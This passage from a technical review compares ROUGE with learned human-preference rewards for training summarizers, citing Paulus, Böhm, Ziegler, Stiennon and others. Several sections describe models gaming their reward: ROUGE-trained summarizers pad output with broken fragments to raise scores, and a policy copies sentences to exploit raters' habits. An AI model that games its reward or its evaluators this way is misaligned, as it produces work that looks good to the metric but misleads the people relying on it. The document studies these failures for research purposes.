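This is about two points for each doubling on Reddit posts. An independent group got within a few points of the original accuracy with different language models and without tuning the learning rate, so the original result is unlikely to have depended on some peculiarity of OpenAI's setup. The reproduction's test was also varied, since the released validation data compare 241 different pairings of summary sources, against 47 in the training data.

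The 6.9B model's accuracy ranged from 63% to 77% across OpenAI's batches of validation comparisons, and the 1B model scored 50.8% on one batch, no better than guessing. Accuracy also varied with how sure the rater was. Raters used a 9-point scale, and Stiennon and colleagues describe both ends as expressing a firm preference, for one summary or the other, and the middle as expressing doubt. Accuracy was 76.5% where raters had marked 9, 58.1% where they had marked 6, and 79.5% at the other end of the scale. Huang and colleagues, who took that end to mean very low confidence, were puzzled that accuracy rose again there. On Stiennon and colleagues' reading, the reward model makes most of its errors on pairs that people also found close, as one would hope.

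If training with this loss works as intended, the gap between two scores should also indicate how often the model is right, which is about 69% of the time when the gap is 0.8. In the reproduction, accuracy rose with the gap but did not follow the predicted curve closely, so the models' probabilities are a rougher guide to accuracy than the formula suggests.

Huang and colleagues also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The trained policy implies a reward for each summary, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the summary's probability under that policy and its probability under the supervised model. DPO uses less computing, but its implied rewards predicted held-out human choices less accurately than ordinary reward models did at all three model sizes.

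### Why accuracy is not enough

Böhm and colleagues argued that a reward should be judged by different standards from a metric. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. Accuracy depends only on whether the reward puts two outputs in the right order, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. If a reward ranks everything correctly but gives all the policy's likely outputs nearly the same score, the policy gets almost no signal about what to change.

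They measure the spread with the variance of the reward over the outputs $y$ that the policy $\pi$ would write for a prompt $x$:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

When other factors are equal, the training time needed to raise the expected quality by a given amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. Because the variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, a reward model that works well for training one policy can be nearly useless for training another.

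Their experiments used general chatbot requests instead of summarization, and an existing reward model in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own outputs and some between other models' outputs. The reward model trained without any of the policy's outputs was right on 76.2% of other models' pairs but only 58.7% of the policy's own. The one trained entirely on the policy's outputs was right on 63.0% of other models' pairs and 66.0% of the policy's own. A test on other models' outputs would therefore have ranked the two in the wrong order for this policy, which is another reason to give weight to same-model pairs like those of Stiennon and colleagues.

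Razin and colleagues also made a perfectly accurate reward with a small spread by squeezing together the scores of the stand-in for human judgment without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale, so the smaller spread was not just a difference in units. The policy improved much more slowly with this reward than with less accurate ones that separated its outputs better. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, because with an inaccurate reward the true quality levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Spread doesn't matter for best-of-N, which only picks the highest-scoring output, so a reward that ranks perfectly is always the best choice for that method.

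## Experiments that trained summarizers to raise ROUGE

Before summarization had reward models, researchers who wanted to train on a score for the whole summary usually chose ROUGE. They hoped to fix two problems with training a model to imitate reference summaries. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls the first problem exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each word from the reference's preceding words, but in use it has to continue from its own. It hasn't practiced recovering from its mistakes, so they accumulate.

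The second problem, which Stiennon and colleagues also raised, is that imitation penalizes harmless rewordings along with real errors. Letting the model continue from its own words during training doesn't solve this if the reference still supplies the targets. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again.

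ROUGE scores a finished text that the model wrote by itself, and it gives some credit for the same content in a different order. But ROUGE counts matching words, which isn't a differentiable function, so training a model to raise its score takes reinforcement learning.

Ranzato and colleagues could not get reinforcement learning to work from a random start, because a random policy with a vocabulary of around 10,000 words has almost no chance of writing something good. Instead, they started from a model trained by imitation. At first they used the reward to train only the last two or three words of each text, then a few more, and eventually all of them. This raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 on a task of turning the first sentence of a news story into a headline.

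They judged the headlines only by automatic scores. Training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80, while training on BLEU raised both BLEU and ROUGE-2. The drop may be partly because they used the recall form of ROUGE-2, which does not penalize extra words.

### Self-critical training

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE as a reward to train a model that writes summaries of several sentences. Their training method came from *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016). It subtracts a baseline from each reward, which makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. Some earlier methods trained an extra model to estimate the baseline. Rennie and colleagues instead used the reward of the model's own greedy output, the text it produces by always choosing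 the most probable next word. Training makes a sampled text more likely only if its reward is higher than the greedy output's.

For each article, the policy therefore writes two summaries, a random sample $y^s$ and a greedy one $\hat{y}$. With $r$ as the ROUGE-L score against the reference, the loss is

$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t}\log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

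where $x$ is the article and the sum is the log-probability of the whole sample. Suppose again that the reference is "the dog bit the postman". The greedy output is "the postman bit the dog", with a ROUGE-L of 0.6, and the sample is "the dog bit a postman", with 0.8. If the policy gave the sample a probability of 0.002, its log-probability is −6.21, and the loss is (0.6 − 0.8) × (−6.21) = 1.24. Doubling the sample's probability would lower the loss to 1.10, so training makes the sample more likely. All five words get the same weight of 0.2, including "a", which matched nothing.

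Now suppose the sample is "a mail carrier was attacked by a dog", which has a ROUGE-L of 0.15. The difference is +0.45, so training makes this sentence less likely, with more than twice the weight. This happens even though the sentence is true and the greedy output is false, because the update depends only on their ROUGE scores.

### More ROUGE, less readable summaries

Paulus and colleagues anticipated that a policy might raise ROUGE without writing better summaries. They therefore also trained a version on a mixture of the two losses,

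$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma)L_{ml}$$

where $L_{ml}$ is the imitation loss. The imitation term acts as an anchor, since it keeps rewarding the policy for giving high probability to human-written sentences. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, which seems to leave imitation almost no influence. But Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, who used the same value, explain that the two losses have very different scales, so the weights do not show how much each one matters.

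All three versions had the same architecture, and both ROUGE-trained versions started from the imitation-trained one. The table gives their ROUGE scores on CNN/DailyMail and human ratings from 1 to 10. For each of 100 articles, five crowd workers rated the summaries without knowing which model had produced each one.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
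| Imitation | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst ratings. The mixture had the best ratings, but its lead over the imitation-trained version was only about 0.3 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) later used the same scale and the same number of articles and raters, and its 95% intervals were ±0.16 to ±0.19. If the earlier ratings varied about as much, the interval for a difference between two models would be roughly ±0.25. The mixture's lead would be just outside that interval, and the loss of readability from training only on ROUGE would be far outside it.

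The most common readability problem was short, broken-off sentences toward the end of a summary. In the published example, about the racing driver Jenson Button missing a race, the ROUGE-only summary begins sensibly but ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.00, compared with 41.58 for imitation and 44.00 for the mixture.

The formula for F1, twice the matches over the total words in both texts, suggests why such endings pay. One more word adds 1 to the total and, if it matches with probability $q$, adds $2q$ to the numerator on average. The expected score rises whenever

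$$q > \frac{F1}{2}$$

At an F1 of 0.4, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has a better than 20% chance of making a new match, whether or not it belongs to a sentence. The final "And" in the Button summary makes a new match, because the reference contains an "and" that the summary had not yet used. The actual reward was ROUGE-L, which also requires matches to be in the same order as in the reference. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, and those summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, often stopping abruptly.

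In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of collapse with a different summarizer. Adding a ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62, but three English speakers' ratings of summaries of 50 articles fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10 for readability and from 5.82 to 5.48 for relevance. The summaries often started reasonably and then drifted into meaningless text. ROUGE-2 also dropped, from 17.78 to 16.30, so in this case the problem was partly visible in a second automatic score.

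### Three systems that added something to ROUGE

Three papers from 2018 used a ROUGE reward as one part of a larger design and had people rate the result. Each compared its final system with the Pointer Generator, a 2017 summarizer trained by imitation, but none had people rate a version of its own system trained without the ROUGE reward.

Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, used one network to select sentences from the article and a second to rewrite each of them. After imitation training for both, reinforcement learning changed only the selector, so the rewriter could not learn to add stray words. The selector received the ROUGE-L score of each rewritten sentence against the corresponding reference sentence, and no reward for surplus sentences. When it stopped selecting, it received the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary.

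Reinforcement learning raised this system's ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04, and a final step that removes repetition raised it to 40.88. Crowd workers judged the complete system more relevant than the Pointer Generator in 137 comparisons and less relevant in 120, with 43 ties. For readability the count was 133 to 128. Even the larger gap would arise by chance about a third of the time between equally good systems. The two systems also differ in architecture and in the repetition step, so a clearer win would still not have shown that the reward was responsible. (Böhm and colleagues later retrained this system with their learned reward.)

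Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, trained a summarizer with two rewards. The first is a version of ROUGE-L that gives more weight to important words, as predicted by a model trained on the answers in a reading-comprehension dataset. The second estimates whether each sentence of the summary follows from the reference, and it scales with the summary's length because very short sentences can otherwise get misleadingly high scores. Training alternated between the two rewards from one batch to the next and kept an imitation term throughout.

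Crowd workers preferred the resulting system to the Pointer Generator by 55 to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability. Gaps this large would each arise by chance only about 3% of the time. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the rewards, because the system has essentially the same architecture as the Pointer Generator and scored about the same on ROUGE before reinforcement learning. But it tests only the full combination of rewards, which raised ROUGE-1 from 39.41 to 40.43. People did not rate the system trained on ROUGE-L alone, which reached 39.99.

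To make summaries copy less, Kryściński and colleagues trained with a reward that gave ROUGE-L 90% of the weight and novelty 10%. Novelty is the share of the summary's 3-grams that do not occur in the article, adjusted for length. They also added a language model, trained on the reference summaries, to help with the wording. They trained versions with and without each component. In the versions with the language model, adding the ROUGE reward to imitation cut the share of new 2-grams from 15.3% to 10.9%, and adding the novelty reward as well raised it to 21.9%. But ROUGE training does not always increase copying. In Pasunuru and Bansal's system, it raised the share of new 2-grams slightly, from 2.2% to 2.7%.

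Human raters evaluated only the final version. It scored 6.35 for readability, below the Pointer Generator's 6.76, and the two scored about the same for relevance. Because several components changed at once, these ratings provide little evidence about ROUGE.

Fabbri and colleagues later had their three experts rate all of these systems on the same 100 articles, from 1 to 5.

| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
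|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer Generator | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| ROUGE reward for selecting sentences | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |
| Saliency and entailment rewards | 3.44 | 4.82 | 4.86 | 3.83 |
| ROUGE and novelty rewards | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |

The experts, too, rated the system with saliency and entailment rewards above the Pointer Generator on all four qualities. The sentence-selecting system lost its small lead in relevance and was much less coherent, perhaps because it rewrites each sentence without seeing the others. Of all the systems the experts rated, the one with the novelty reward scored lowest on every quality. Invented phrases raise the novelty reward just as good paraphrases do, which may have contributed to the system's low consistency.

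### Changing only the reward

Two of the 2019 papers compared rewards within a single summarizer. Scialom and colleagues combined ROUGE-L with two scores from SummaQA, their question-answering metric, and chose the weights by fitting the human ratings from Paulus and colleagues' experiment. ROUGE-L alone had a Spearman correlation of only 0.13 with those ratings for readability and 0.18 for relevance. Reinforcement learning on the combination raised the summarizer's relevance score from 5.82 to 6.21 and left its readability about the same, at 6.96.

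They take this as evidence that a better reward makes the imitation term unnecessary for readable summaries, but their own settings are evidence against this. They used $\gamma = 0.5$, which weights the two losses equally, whereas $\gamma = 0.9984$ weights the reinforcement loss 624 times as heavily as the imitation loss. The paper is also unclear about which $\gamma$ it used with the ROUGE-only reward, so a heavier weight on imitation could explain part of the difference in readability. In one comparison that kept $\gamma$ fixed, readability fell from 6.96 to 5.94 when all three scores in the reward had equal weight, which gave ROUGE-L a larger share.

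Li and colleagues trained one summarizer with ROUGE-L as the reward and another with BERTScore, using the same imitation term for both. On CNN/DailyMail, crowd workers rated the BERTScore version's summaries more relevant in 51% of comparisons and less relevant in 34%. They rated them more fluent in 56% and less fluent in 29%. Even with the imitation term, about 67% of the 5-grams in the ROUGE version's summaries were repeats, compared with 26% for the BERTScore version. Paulus and colleagues had blocked repeated 3-grams when generating summaries, but Li and colleagues deliberately did not. The good ratings for the earlier mixture may therefore be partly due to the block as well as to imitation.

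Raters also preferred a version trained on BERTScore with no imitation term to the anchored ROUGE version, by 49% to 39% for relevance and 54% to 32% for fluency. So dropping imitation during reinforcement learning doesn't ruin a summarizer under every reward. The raters never compared any of these versions with the imitation-trained starting model, so the experiment doesn't show whether anchored ROUGE training helped or hurt.

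Gains in a metric may not even come from the reward. In machine translation, *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) attributes them largely to the model concentrating its probability on words it already favoured. Giving every output a reward of 1 improved BLEU about as much as using BLEU as the reward. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) contradicts this finding. In its experiments, a constant reward lowered the scores or, with smaller training steps, raised BLEU by only 0.09 points on average. In self-critical training, a constant reward would have no effect because the sampled and greedy outputs would always receive the same reward.

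The best direct evidence that ROUGE training can help is still the mixture of imitation and ROUGE training tested by Paulus and colleagues, which gained about 0.3 points on a 10-point scale. On a second dataset, of *New York Times* articles, imitation reached a ROUGE-1 of 44.26, the mixture 47.03 and pure ROUGE training 47.22. Someone choosing by those scores alone would have picked pure ROUGE training, which produced the least readable summaries on CNN/DailyMail.

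## Direct comparisons of ROUGE and learned rewards, 2019 to 2021

Scialom's and Li's groups had replaced ROUGE with other automatic scores. Two projects compared ROUGE with a score learned from human ratings, changing as little else as possible, and asked people which summaries were better. Böhm and colleagues trained the same summarizer once with each kind of reward, and Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE and their reward models to choose from the same large pool of summaries. OpenAI's 2019 project and a 2021 project on summarizing books never optimized ROUGE, but both reported it alongside human judgments of models trained on human feedback.

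### One summarizer, two rewards

Böhm's group used Chen and Bansal's system, in which reinforcement learning trains only the network that selects sentences, not the one that rewrites them. The original selector earned ROUGE scores for each rewritten sentence and for the finished summary. In the new version, each sentence earned the change that it made to the learned score $R$ of the whole summary,

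$$r_t = R(x, y_{1:t}) - R(x, y_{1:t-1})$$

where $x$ is the article and $y_{1:t}$ is the summary's first $t$ sentences. The finished summary then earned its own learned score.

Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 randomly chosen CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale of 1 to 3. They considered whether each summary was informative, concise, grammatical and faithful to the article.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Articles on which it was rated higher |
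|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from human ratings | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The ROUGE version scored 1.7 points higher on ROUGE-1, more than three times the typical published improvement, so by the field's usual standard it would have been judged clearly better. But the raters scored the version with the learned reward higher on 15 articles and lower on 3, with 2 ties. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

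The test also suggests that the reward had learned something more general than which systems' styles raters tended to like. Both sets of summaries in the test came from versions of Chen and Bansal's system, which was not among the four that supplied the reward's training summaries.

Twenty articles and three raters are enough to suggest which version was better, but they give only a rough idea of how much better. The versions also differ in two ways besides the source of the reward. First, the selector with the learned reward had to stop adding sentences once its summary reached 1.2 times the length of the reference. Böhm and colleagues chose this limit because the original system's summaries were about that long, so a preference for longer or shorter summaries is unlikely to explain the ratings. But the rule also gives the new version the length of a human-written summary, which no summarizer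 would have for a new article.

The second difference is how the rewards treat repetition. Six of the ROUGE version's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the learned-reward version. The ROUGE reward scores each sentence separately, so a sentence that repeats an earlier one can still be rewarded if it resembles the next sentence of the reference. The learned reward depends on the whole summary at every step. The experiment did not include a ROUGE reward calculated as the change in the whole summary's score, which might also have reduced repetition.

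Neither reward could improve the rewriting network, which made factual errors in both versions. For example, one article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was almost two hours late for a workout. The summary said that Mayweather had promised to be on time for the fight.

### Three extractive summarizers

Böhm's group also tested the learned reward on a system that only copies sentences. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles alongside those of Refresh and a version of Chen and Bansal's system without the rewriting step, both trained with ROUGE rewards.

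| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average rating (1 to 3) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | Learned | 39.6 | 2.52 | 85.6 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 | 83.4 |
| Chen and Bansal, copying only | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 | 94.5 |

ROUGE-1 ranks the three systems in the opposite order from the raters. Length may partly explain this. Böhm's group cite a finding that, among summaries of 50 to 110 tokens, longer ones get higher ROUGE F1 scores, and the system with the highest ROUGE-1 score wrote the longest summaries. Four of its 30 summaries also contained redundant sentences, which the raters disliked.

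This test is weaker evidence about rewards than the first one, because the systems differ in much more than their rewards. Refresh and the system by Chen and Bansal each learn one policy from many articles and apply it to new ones. NeuralTD trains a new policy for every article it summarizes, including the test articles, which requires a reference-free reward.

NeuralTD also received a bonus of 0.5 for each sentence it selected from the lead-3 baseline, the article's first three sentences. The researchers tried several bonus sizes and picked one by reading the resulting summaries, so some of their own judgment went directly into the system. Nobody rated a version without the bonus, or one that combined the bonus with a ROUGE reward.

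### People preferred the copier

Ziegler and colleagues trained policies on human choices and nothing on ROUGE. They then compared the policies with other summarizers, using both ROUGE and human judgment. Their main policy started from a general language model and learned from 60,000 human choices without imitating reference summaries. The table compares it with four alternatives. For each pair of systems, three raters chose the better summary of each of 1,024 articles or posts, and the majority decided. Each cell gives the policy's result first.

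| Policy compared with | People, Reddit | ROUGE-1, Reddit | People, news | ROUGE-1, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model before training | 96% to 4% | 16.8 to 15.9 | 91% to 9% | 37.4 to 28.4 |
| Supervised model | 97% to 3% | 16.8 to 17.5 | 80% to 20% | 37.4 to 39.5 |
| Supervised model, then trained on human choices | 80% to 20% | 16.8 to 18.4 | 74% to 26% | 37.4 to 40.1 |
| First three sentences | 45% to 55% | 16.8 to 17.4 | 40% to 60% | 37.4 to 40.4 |

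On both datasets, the raters' preferences match the ROUGE-1 ranking in the first and last comparisons and contradict it in the middle two. The disagreements are large. On Reddit posts, the raters chose the policy over the supervised model 97% of the time, although the policy had a lower ROUGE-1 score.

Copying explains much of this pattern. The policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the version that started from the supervised model. The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The source fully supported 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model and 11 and 20 for the version that started from it. The latter two models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or joining parts of different sentences into false statements.

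The raters therefore had a good reason to prefer the copier that ROUGE did not capture. But they also preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, which is hard to defend as a judgment of summary quality. Some of them seem to have rewarded copying for its own sake. The experiment is good evidence that training on ROUGE and training on a reward learned from people can produce different summarizers, but much weaker evidence that the people's preferences were right.

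### The best of 2,048 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their reward models by best-of-N selection. One supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post. The researchers selected the summary that scored highest on ROUGE or on a reward model, and had people judge the selections. The three reward models tested were the final versions with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version trained on about three-quarters as much data.

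Best-of-N is a fair way to compare two scores because both are used to choose from the same summaries. It also involves no training, so there is no learning rate or other setting that might suit one reward better than another. Only the order of the scores matters, so ROUGE can be compared with a reward model even though ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 and the model's output can be any number.

The same $N$ also applies about the same amount of pressure whichever score does the selecting. The usual measure of this pressure is the KL divergence from the original model. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to produce each output than the original model was:

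$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

For best-of-N, the value follows from ranks alone. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible summaries, weighted by probability, that score lower than a given summary. For a single random summary, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ falls below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$, so its density at $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$. Selection has made a summary at that rank $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

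$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula does not depend on what the score measures. It gives 1.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at $N = 8$, 3.2 at $N = 64$, and 6.6 at $N = 2{,}048$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound. It overstates the distance when the model often writes the same text twice. For a model with only two equally likely outputs, the true KL divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however large $N$ is. The formula is nearly exact if every output has a probability far below $1/N^2$, which is about one in 4 million for $N = 2{,}048$. A 30-token summary whose tokens each had a probability of one-half would have a probability of about one in a billion, so 6.6 nats is probably close to the true value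 here. Ties also weaken the selection slightly, and scores based on word counts tie more often than a neural network's scores.

The selection method can't easily explain a weak result for ROUGE either. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) proved that, within a broad class of methods, best-of-N achieves essentially the highest possible win rate over the original model for a given KL divergence. That win rate is measured by the same score used to select the summary. With 2,048 samples and no ties, the selected summary outscores a fresh sample 99.95% of the time. If people agreed perfectly with the score, they would prefer the selected summary just as often.

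ROUGE also had an advantage in this test because it could use the human-written reference for every post, whereas the reward models had only the post. Even so, as $N$ grew, the quality of the selected summaries peaked sooner and at a substantially lower rate of human preference with ROUGE than with any of the three reward models, including the earlier one trained on less data. Past the peak, quality fell, and it fell faster with ROUGE.

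This is consistent with the finding that reward models predict more accurately than ROUGE which of two summaries from the same model a rater would choose. Best-of-N turns modest differences in accuracy into larger differences in outcome, because the selected summary has to score higher than all the others.

Selecting summaries by ROUGE may also have limited how good they could be. The more a summary resembles the reference, the closer it comes to the reference's quality, and a perfect ROUGE score would usually mean reproducing the reference. When people judge outputs against the references, a copy can only tie. ROUGE could pass that level only by selecting summaries that happen to be better than the reference despite resembling it. A reward model doesn't have this limit because it scores summaries without using the reference.

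The raters' preference for longer summaries probably does not explain the result. In random pairs from this 1.3-billion-parameter model, the longer summary had the higher ROUGE score 58.6% of the time. It had the higher reward 52.6% and 54.3% of the time under the two final reward models. If anything, longer summaries scored higher more often under ROUGE than under the reward models, at least before heavy selection.

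### Policies trained on human comparisons

The best-known results of the project come from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each policy started as a supervised model, wrote a summary, and received this reward for it:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the policy in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the supervised model. Averaged over the policy's summaries, it equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single way of writing. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues had used the same kind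 of penalty in 2019.

The policy that maximizes this reward has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for their main policies. At that value, if two summaries are equally likely under the supervised model and one scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring one $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as often. Actual training only approaches this ideal. The final policies diverged from the supervised model by 18 nats at 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats at 6.7 billion, so their average penalties were 0.9 and 0.7.

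The main test measured how often raters preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one written by the post's author. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy won 70% of the time, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

Some of this gain came from length. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write close to the maximum of 48 tokens. To correct for this, the team fitted a model to the human comparisons in which the log-odds of preferring a summary by policy $A$ to one by policy $B$ are

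$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = a_A - a_B + b\,\ln\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

where $\ell$ is length, each $a$ is the quality of a policy, and $b$ is the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero estimates how the policies would compare at equal lengths. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy then beats the references about 65% of the time instead of 70%. Length accounts for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The correction assumes that length matters equally for every policy, which is a simplification, but the policy also did better than the supervised model at every length the team examined.

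Raters also scored the policies' summaries higher than the supervised models' on 7-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, with the largest improvement in coverage. They gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries, compared with 20% of the supervised model's and 23% of the references.

Human preference rose a great deal, but ROUGE barely changed. With the sampling setting used in the human tests, where the model always picks the most likely next token, the policies had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models. When the models sampled more randomly, the policies had higher scores. Changing the randomness affected a supervised model's ROUGE score more than making the model larger did, so the small drop is not a reliable sign that training on human feedback lowers ROUGE.

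The team also gave the models news articles, without any further training, and had people rate the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B human-feedback policy, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summary | 314 | 5.54 |
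| T5, an 11B supervised model trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, the human-feedback policies scored higher than the supervised models trained on Reddit, both in ROUGE and in human ratings. The supervised models trained on news had much higher ROUGE scores than the policies, but people rated the news-trained model only 0.15 points higher than the policy of the same size. Models trained on news references learn their typical length and phrasing, and matching these raises ROUGE scores.

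The table also shows that imitation can work well. T5 learned from reference summaries, and its own summaries got higher ratings than the references. Its summaries were much longer than the human-feedback policy's, and at similar lengths the policy nearly matched it, but these data don't show that human feedback beats supervised training on news.

Huang and colleagues later reproduced the main pattern on Reddit posts with openly available models. Their trained policies improved with size, and those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy.

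None of these experiments trained a large policy on ROUGE by reinforcement learning. The evidence against ROUGE at this scale comes only from selecting among samples, and selecting from 2,048 samples produces a KL divergence of at most 6.6 nats from the original model, far less than the 14 to 18 nats of the final policies. A defender of ROUGE could argue that a KL penalty might have kept a policy trained on it readable, as the imitation term seemed to do for Paulus and colleagues.

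There is some indirect evidence against this defense. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, people judged the summaries to be about equally good, even though the trained policy had moved further from the supervised model. If the same is true of ROUGE, a policy trained on ROUGE would peak at about the same quality as best-of-N did. But they showed this only for learned reward models. Böhm's experiment used reinforcement learning for both rewards, but in a small system where only the sentence selector was trained.

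### The raters who trained the reward also judged the results

In both of OpenAI's projects on Reddit posts, the people who judged the final summaries came from the same pool as those whose choices trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous" because a policy that exploits its raters' bad habits will look good to those same raters, as their own policy did when it copied sentences from the source text.

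The problem also biases the comparison against ROUGE, because only the reward model learned from the raters and benefits from their peculiarities.

The second project has better evidence than the first that its raters were reliable. In its main evaluations, the raters agreed with the researchers 73% of the time (±3 points) and with one another 73% of the time (±2 points). If they had shared a strong habit that the researchers lacked, they should have agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. The team also checked whether the raters' standards drifted by including comparisons of supervised summaries with references in most batches, and the results stayed about the same throughout.

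These checks show that about 80 contractors had learned to apply the researchers' idea of a good summary, but not that other readers share it. For example, the instructions ranked capturing the essence of the post above conciseness, and someone who wants the shortest possible summary might choose differently. Böhm's test is stronger on this point despite its small size, because crowd workers supplied the ratings that trained the reward and a separate group judged the summaries.

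### Comparisons against demonstrations

Better data, rather than the training method, may also explain why the human-feedback policies did well. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote quickly and without pay, while the reward models learned from thousands of hours of work by paid, trained raters. Stiennon and colleagues could have spent the same money on having those raters write good summaries, then trained a supervised model on those summaries. They acknowledge that they did not do this because it would have cost too much.

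The two methods also used different sets of posts. Reinforcement learning needs no reference summaries, so the policies could train on posts whose summaries the team had rejected. This raised the number of available posts from about 123,000 to about 288,000, before the team set some aside for validation.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran the missing comparison on a different task. Their system splits a book into passages, summarizes each one, then repeatedly joins and condenses the summaries until one short summary is left. The same raters wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries, so the two kinds of data were similar in quality. The test used a 6-billion-parameter model and covered only the first step, summarizing single passages.

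With little data, a comparison was about as useful for training as a written summary. A policy trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as a supervised model trained on 10,000 written summaries. When both had twice as much data, the policy was significantly better. Raters also took only a third as long to make a comparison as to write a summary, so the mixed data took them about two-thirds as long to produce as the same number of written summaries.

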